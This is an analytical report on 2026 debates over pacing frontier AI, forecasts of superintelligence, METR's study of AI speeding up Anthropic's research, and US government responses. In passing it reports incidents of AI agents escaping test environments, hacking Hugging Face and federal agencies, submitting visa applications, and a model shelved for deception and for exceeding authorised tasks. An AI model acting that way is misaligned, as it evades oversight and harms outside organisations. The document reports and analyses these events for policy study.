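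The contradiction is less serious than Bauschard suggests, since Amodei can fear either outcome without knowing which will occur. The question about the size of a lead is harder to answer. A government that wants to use its lead to work on safety has to know how long the lead is, and it can't learn that by comparing models.

*America First*, a reply to the staff's statement, challenges the limit from the opposite side. It starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could pace AI alone. It notes that people who say China would overtake a slower America sometimes make other claims about Chinese progress that suggest otherwise. If Chinese companies mainly follow American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too. The American lead would then shrink less than the calculation above assumes, though nobody could be confident of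 this until somebody tried it.

*AI 2040* argued that a domestic slowdown would not be enough. At the end of November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, negotiate hard for a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei and Lifland largely agree about how fast AI is moving but disagree about how long alignment will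 take.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei's first essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York, and other chief executives replied within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About an hour after it appeared, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". This surprised people because Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, had stayed out of other recent appeals. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

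Only Altman made a promise, which was that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he added that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. He had also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without committing their companies to anything. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the companies, had dissented two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

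None of these short replies named a date for superintelligence. In 2024 and 2025, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all given dates without asking for a slowdown, so a near date alone had not persuaded them to ask for one. By that Saturday, AI development had sped up, OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and politicians had begun to respond. Berkowitz mentions members of Congress who were begging to stay in session to do something about AI, and a push by Senator Bernie Sanders to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Compared with a forced pause or a ban, milder limits that the companies had helped to design would have looked attractive.

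### The white paper on an intelligence explosion

At the end of September, Chan and colleagues published their paper on automated AI research, a day before several companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the co-authors. The paper mainly forecasts how the automation of AI research will progress. Its evidence includes Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that by the middle of 2028, AI will be able to carry out research projects that take months. They use the Hugging Face incident to illustrate how people might lose control as research is automated.

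Their most quoted estimate is that a year's worth of progress could take about five weeks. It restates the tenfold speedup that they calculate for full automation, since

52 weeks ÷ 10 = 5.2 weeks.

The estimate holds only if nothing else slows the research, and Chan and colleagues concede several possible bottlenecks:

| Possible bottleneck | How it could slow progress | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
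| Diminishing returns | Good ideas become harder to find, and researchers duplicate each other's work | Limited data suggest that a growing AI workforce would outrun this |
| Compute | Testing ideas takes chips as well as researchers | Mixed, and dependent on how large the experiments must be |
| Data | After 2028, new internet text will not support even the current pace | AI can learn from its own checked attempts in mathematics and programming, but perhaps not in biology |
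| Tasks that resist automation | People would still have to do them | A theoretical model suggests that fast enough automation could overcome this, but nobody knows which tasks would remain |
| Slow processes | A training run can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

The three-month training run in the last row is a problem for the five-week figure. In those 13 weeks, the field would make as much progress as it used to make in 2.5 years (13 ÷ 5.2), so a model would be badly out of date before its training finished. Companies could avoid this by repeatedly improving one model instead of starting afresh, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far either can go. They also say that the productivity gains measured so far had not reached the level needed to start an explosion, and they rightly use "could" in their claim.

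They want reports on automation first, but they also propose other measures. Governments could place independent auditors inside companies, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centers. They could also require companies to run risky tests on networks cut off from the internet, which is an understandable request after the events at Hugging Face. Countries should negotiate agreements, fund research on how to verify them, and make clear whether they would try to deter a rival's automated research. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing down every company except one they favor.

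Most of this is preparation. As in the staff's statement, the forecast is a reason to have the tools ready, because an intelligence explosion would happen faster than a legislature could act. This is a sensible use of an uncertain forecast, because if no explosion comes, governments will have lost only the modest sum they spent on auditors and war games.

### Why not just slow down?

On the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules written in their own favor) "or an election-season psyop".

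Martin, who worked on national security at the Treasury before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic might each prefer that both slow down. But if OpenAI slows down, Anthropic gains customers by racing, and if OpenAI races, Anthropic loses customers by slowing down. Each therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so a company can sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to follow it alone.

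That answers only part of the challenge. Amodei argues that a country with a lead can slow down by the length of that lead without falling behind, and the same holds for a company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as the company that is winning the race. If so, it could have slowed down by some weeks without losing its lead, and Sacks was entitled to ask why it had not offered to.

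Karpf is suspicious for other reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks obey supervisors who can impose serious penalties, while METR can't fine anyone. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

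The evidence about motives is mixed. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, and AI stocks fell after the weekend, so talk of a slowdown had a financial cost. Heck asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would supply the penalties that Karpf found missing, but it might also suit a large company that could afford to comply. The critics mostly address whether Anthropic would profit from a rule, which is a separate question from whether the rule is needed.

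Bengio took the doubts about the companies furthest. On October 8, ten days after the white paper he had written with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The usual reply is that less careful people would replace those who left. The summer offered some support to both sides. The staff's statement carried weight because its signatories still worked on the systems they described, and embedded evaluators will need colleagues willing to show them what matters, but Coxon reached a far larger public by leaving.

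### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint followed internal safety tests, not a forecast or an accident. In August, the company had already said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

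Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 could support OpenAI's decision to shelve the model as easily as someone who expects it in 2028. The same is true of the rules that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023. But OpenAI's decision covered only one product, and the company both set the standard and judged the result. A rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were internal. OpenAI kept working on the series, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after the shelved model was due.

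## October and November 2026: forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given this only even odds of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. The biggest was a METR study of a single company, Anthropic, published five days before the announcement.

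### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August and October, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured progress with an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests into one score. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecasts, the score had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and had risen at a rate of about 29 points a year since then. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

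That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 times, which would leave almost no speed-up to explain, to 2.9 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The interviews suggest how AI might help. One researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to program and run, and that AI's help now made more of them worth trying. Others handed agents as many as ten ideas at once.

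Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The published curve supports the figure of 1.9, but the 80 percent depends much more on METR's reading of private material, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

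Even so, this was better evidence than the public had seen before. Sarma and colleagues had written in April that the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability was how much AI speeds up AI research. They also suggested that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI came to substantially automate more than half of that research. Anthropic put the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision at 26 percent in August, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The two measures may not match exactly, but at that rate Anthropic could pass 50 percent soon.

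METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses what Anthropic told the public about this risk in August. METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 凤凰网, both sides leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been reached, and METR believed the public report had understated the speed-up. Many proposals for containment depend on thresholds like this one, yet two groups with access to the same private data could not say for certain whether a company had crossed a threshold it had set itself.

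### From 1.9 to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues needed to know how much faster AI alone was making progress. If the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

or about 1.7 times the historical pace. The same sum gives very different answers with METR's other figures, or with a smaller share for AI:

| Total speed-up | Share of the extra speed due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
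|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (other companies' models included) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 80% | 1.1 |

When the group used its current model to reproduce the approximate course of *AI 2027*, AI's contribution did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027. So in November 2026 Anthropic appeared to be five months ahead of that scenario, which its authors had come to consider too fast.

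It was ahead on this measure only. In August the group had compared *AI 2027* with events on a range of measures and concluded that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. Part of the shift from behind to ahead in three months comes from using a different measure.

The new figure was also unlikely under the group's model. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues attribute the mismatch mostly to errors in the model rather than in the report of the new figure. Since that report is partly a guess about redacted evidence, I expect a more cautious reader to split the blame more evenly.

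### What the forecasters now expect

Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. They think the first, the superhuman AI researcher, will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. They give the second, "top-expert-dominating AI", a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. This AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

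The second milestone falls slightly short of superintelligence, which requires outperforming the best people by a wide margin. Commentators often ignored the difference. The update's title also makes a stronger claim than its text, that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all".

The table shows how far the authors have moved from their earlier dates. It gives the years by which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, which for them means roughly the second milestone. Kokotajlo's dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

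| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates moved later throughout 2025, then earlier. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update quotes Kokotajlo's median that month for the second milestone as November 2028, with a 23 percent chance of it by the end of 2027. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher was December 2028, a month after the milestone it is supposed to lead to, so dates this precise evidently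 shouldn't be taken literally.

Kokotajlo went from 23 percent to at least 35 percent in under three months. Lifland moved much further in ten months, from even odds by 2035 to at least 35 percent by the end of 2027. In August, Brendan Halstead, another author, gave fully automated coding a 60 percent chance by January 2030. Automated research is a harder target, but by November Halstead thought it likely two years before that date.

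All these forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies did, the absence of superintelligence in 2027 would not make the forecasts wrong.

### Six methods, mostly one company

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
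| AI's judgment about what to research, continued along its recent trend | July or September 2027 |
| The growing boost to software research from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, extrapolated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

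The first method produces the earliest date. The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulated futures would reach that speed. In those few, AI tends to have good research judgment already, so they reach the milestone quickly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining futures were growing more slowly.

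Five of the six methods point to 2027, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because several of them use Anthropic's data. If the company's acceleration turned out to be smaller or to have another cause, more than one forecast would change. Davidson's model depends on the separate assumption that better software can sustain an explosion without more chips. The authors warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

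They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on course to align a superhuman researcher, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself, so an American company that rushed to build one might not keep its lead for long.

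Here the forecasters explicitly give a date as a reason for containment. The same group had already proposed a US–Chinese deal in July, when it expected superintelligence later, so the new forecast only made the request more urgent. Less than fourteen months remained until the end of 2027, compared with eight years in the earlier treaty example.

### The case against 2027

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's study that largely confirmed its findings, then had second thoughts. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins with the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt that step because AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give those people no reason to change their minds about other fields.

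This objection applies much more to the 35 to 65 percent forecast than to the forecast of a superhuman researcher. Tadepalli thinks such a bottleneck is plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

The next objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt suggests that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks something like this very likely happened, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

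Even if we grant all of that, a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 ÷ 1.24) remains unexplained. AI would also deserve some indirect credit if its help was the reason for buying the extra chips.

Tadepalli's third objection concerns how much AI speeds up each researcher. Anthropic's staff answered informal polls with emoji reactions, and the speed-up they reported reached 12 times in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a speed-up of 7 times would be enough to explain most of the acceleration, but now thinks that figure is absurd because it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models.

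The 98 percent fits a rule in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because people get in each other's way. Under that rule, making everyone seven times as fast raises output as much as having 7² = 49 times as many people. The company could then lose 48 of every 49 researchers, or about 98 percent, and still produce as much as before.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of

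1 ÷ √0.6 ≈ 1.3.

With a figure like that, the model predicts that AI makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers worked at another company and compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. But the older AI, GPT-5.2, dates from late 2025, around when Anthropic's acceleration began, so it is about the right baseline here.

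Together, the extra experimental compute and the smaller estimate of AI's help give 1.24 × 1.11, or about 1.4. This is well below METR's main figure of 1.9 but matches the figure METR got when it included other companies' models. The dispute over causes therefore depends partly on which measurement of the acceleration is right.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models had caught up with the leaders on public tests that autumn. If AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have moved further ahead. This is a reasonable argument against one company gaining a permanent lead, but a weaker one against a general acceleration, since every company could speed up at once.

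### Pretraining loss and a Millennium Prize problem

On November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws predict that the decline would slow.

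This makes it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a quirk of Anthropic's index. But the loss alone can't be used to determine why it is falling, since more compute, better data and AI's help with research could each lower it. A sevenfold change in the rate also doesn't mean that models were becoming useful seven times faster. OpenAI published the record twelve days after the AI Futures Project's update, so the new dates were not based on it.

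Earlier forecasts are easier to test in mathematics. LEAP's median expert had given AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. OpenAI's proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, came in September 2026.

The panel gave the proof a 20 percent chance, so a single miss like this does not discredit the panel. It should still shift opinion toward people who had expected faster progress. Suppose a reader had trusted the panel and a rival forecaster equally, and the rival had given the proof a 60 percent chance. The proof was three times as likely on the rival's view, so the reader should now favor the rival by three to one, at least about mathematics.

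Other forecasters, like the panel, underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. What company leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. By contrast, jessicata's review found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, though the two writers scored different predictions over different periods.

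A computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is right, as it can with answers to the tests in Anthropic's index, so AI can practice on such tasks without waiting for a person's verdict. Choosing a research direction, running a company or persuading a legislature doesn't give such quick feedback. The biggest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence in 2027 and those who don't are about these tasks.

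### Kokotajlo, Erdil and others who moved

In a discussion with Ege Erdil that November, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, while Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Erdil had argued in 2025 that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold research back, whereas in Kokotajlo's model automated researchers can do much more with the chips they have.

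Erdil's 20 percent is low only compared with the other forecasts. In 2025 he gave the full automation of remote work about a 30 percent chance within ten years, which, spread evenly, comes to roughly 11 percent by the end of 2028. The two events are different, but the figures suggest that even a well-known skeptic of early dates had come to think them more likely. The case for containment depends only on the premise that superintelligence may come soon, and a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is already high for that purpose.

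The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, attributes the new forecasts to concern that AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

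Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of the new forecasts came from people who should have changed their minds months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had stressed METR's finding that no bottleneck was yet visible. He wants plans that would work whether the decisive events came in 2027 or later, which seems a better use of these forecasts than picking one of the dates.

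These are the opinions of a small number of people who follow AI closely and influence one another. Kokotajlo gave his date of late 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, with whom he had co-written *AI 2040*. Tadepalli later used Greenblatt's model to argue for a slower view. Several of them also changed their minds after reading the same METR study, so each new date adds less evidence than an independent forecast would.

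The larger groups had not given new forecasts. LEAP's experts gave their median of 2050 in the spring, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's study, and the latest published dates from conference authors were from October 2023. In early September, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, was February 2033, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's August update. As of November 2026, no published survey showed that AI researchers expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028.

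### More than half favor slowing or stopping

On November 7, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This finding does not show when they expected superintelligence. Sandle took it as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

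In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent of respondents preferred slower progress. A rise from that to more than half would be large, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 2023 question was about global progress, with any change of speed affecting every project equally. Researchers asked about slowing or stopping frontier development think of a few large companies, and they might gladly see those companies slow down while wanting the rest of the field to speed up. The researchers who replied may also have been more worried than those who didn't.

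If the change is real, forecasts of an earlier date for HLMI may not have caused it. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers became less worried even as their expected date for HLMI moved much closer. By November 2026, they had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and heard the heads of the leading companies ask for a slower pace. Either could have led a researcher who still expected HLMI in 2047 to want a slowdown.

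## June to December 2026: what governments did and the reasons they gave

The AI Futures Project published its forecast for 2027 on November 10, 2026. By then the US government had set up early access to new models, made Anthropic withdraw two new models for nearly three weeks, and signed a safety accord with six companies. The November forecast can't have caused these actions, though earlier forecasts might have. Officials gave reasons for most of them.

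### Thirty days of early access

President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI planned for May 21. He did not want anything to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). His administration issued a revised order on June 2. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final text allowed 30 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the technology industry and for allies such as David Sacks.

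Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

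All of this is voluntary for the companies, and the order contains an explicit statement that it creates no licensing requirement for new models. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could do a laboratory's AI research by itself but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it, although the forecasters fear that kind of model most. A company can keep training its next model while the NSA examines the last one, so the 30 days need not slow development.

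Trump's stated reasons for the order were innovation, cybersecurity and "global AI dominance". The order contains nothing about superintelligence or systems escaping human control, and most of its instructions concern defending computer networks and repairing software flaws. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the regulations Trump had removed or opposed.

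The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9 from a coalition of advocates, asked Trump to publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore do not know how good at hacking a model has to be before the NSA gets involved.

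### Two models go offline

The government took a much harsher step on June 12, ten days after the order, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

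The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI. They were in effect a binding licensing rule. The June 2 order had not ruled out such a rule, because it left agencies' powers under other laws unchanged.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relays Anthropic's account that officials cited national security and were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. Thomas and colleagues mention a wider fear that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. These are reasons to keep existing models from certain users, but not to stop anyone from building more powerful ones, which Anthropic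 remained free to do.

Some lawyers doubted that export law gave Lutnick this authority. The law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that he had applied it to the mere use of a model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review.

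The department first allowed access for selected partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. LEAP's panel had estimated the odds of a restriction on a model's first release. The OpenAI case came closer to that than the Anthropic order did, because GPT-5.6 was new, but it involved only a request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats both cases as licensing in practice.

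Governments can act quickly to contain AI. A single government letter under existing law took two of Anthropic's models, among the most capable in the world, off the market the same day. This worked because Anthropic is an American company, and it would not have worked on a Chinese one.

### An accord with four layers

The next measure came on September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay on pacing and the replies from other chief executives. Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies, and six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in the government's later statements. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

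| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently |
| Committee of independent directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them |

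The reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* that he compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described them as a start.

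The passage about hacking almost certainly reflects the summer's incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Nextgov had just reported that OpenAI's agents had obtained data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

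Duball also counts the executives' calls for pacing as background, but the accord sets no limit on pace. It resembles only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, outside evaluators, though under the accord a company hires its own auditor. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety, which, if true, would make pacing pointless. Amodei said after the same meeting that the companies needed to work together to win the race and to win it safely.

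*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Congress offered no legislative alternative, and the speed of AI progress helped to explain why. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. Bengio had told senators in 2023 that the speed of AI was a reason to legislate faster.

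### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On the day the accord was signed, Trump issued an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The accord's title is therefore not an official admission that superintelligence is near. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stayed the same. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Stanciuc's headline groups the change with the renaming of a gulf and a lake.

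Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord, too, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. By this usage, even a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits counts as super intelligence. An official who uses the phrase is therefore not making a forecast, and counting its appearances in government documents would not show what the government expects.

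Trump likes the word "superintelligence" because, as he said on December 4, AI is "not artificial, it's super". He added, "Sometimes it might be too super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He was referring to today's AI, or at least not to any particular future AI. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Meanwhile, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used "superintelligence" in the older sense when he warned that it was coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to machines.

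The new usage could cause trouble for campaigners. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would mean a ban on developing any AI as the federal government now uses the word. Anyone drafting a narrower law will have to define the term carefully.

### A task force and its deadlines

According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five days earlier, Trump had named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers, but not the FTC. The group also had to reconcile Cabinet factions fiercely divided over AI, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, so the administration had no single view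 for the forecasts to change.

An incident during a test prompted the task force's first action. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Semafor (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and told the laboratories to report rogue behavior by their models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the task force's 120-day clock started when it adopted the charter, the 120 days end on February 12, 2027.

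The September accord had no dates, but on December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

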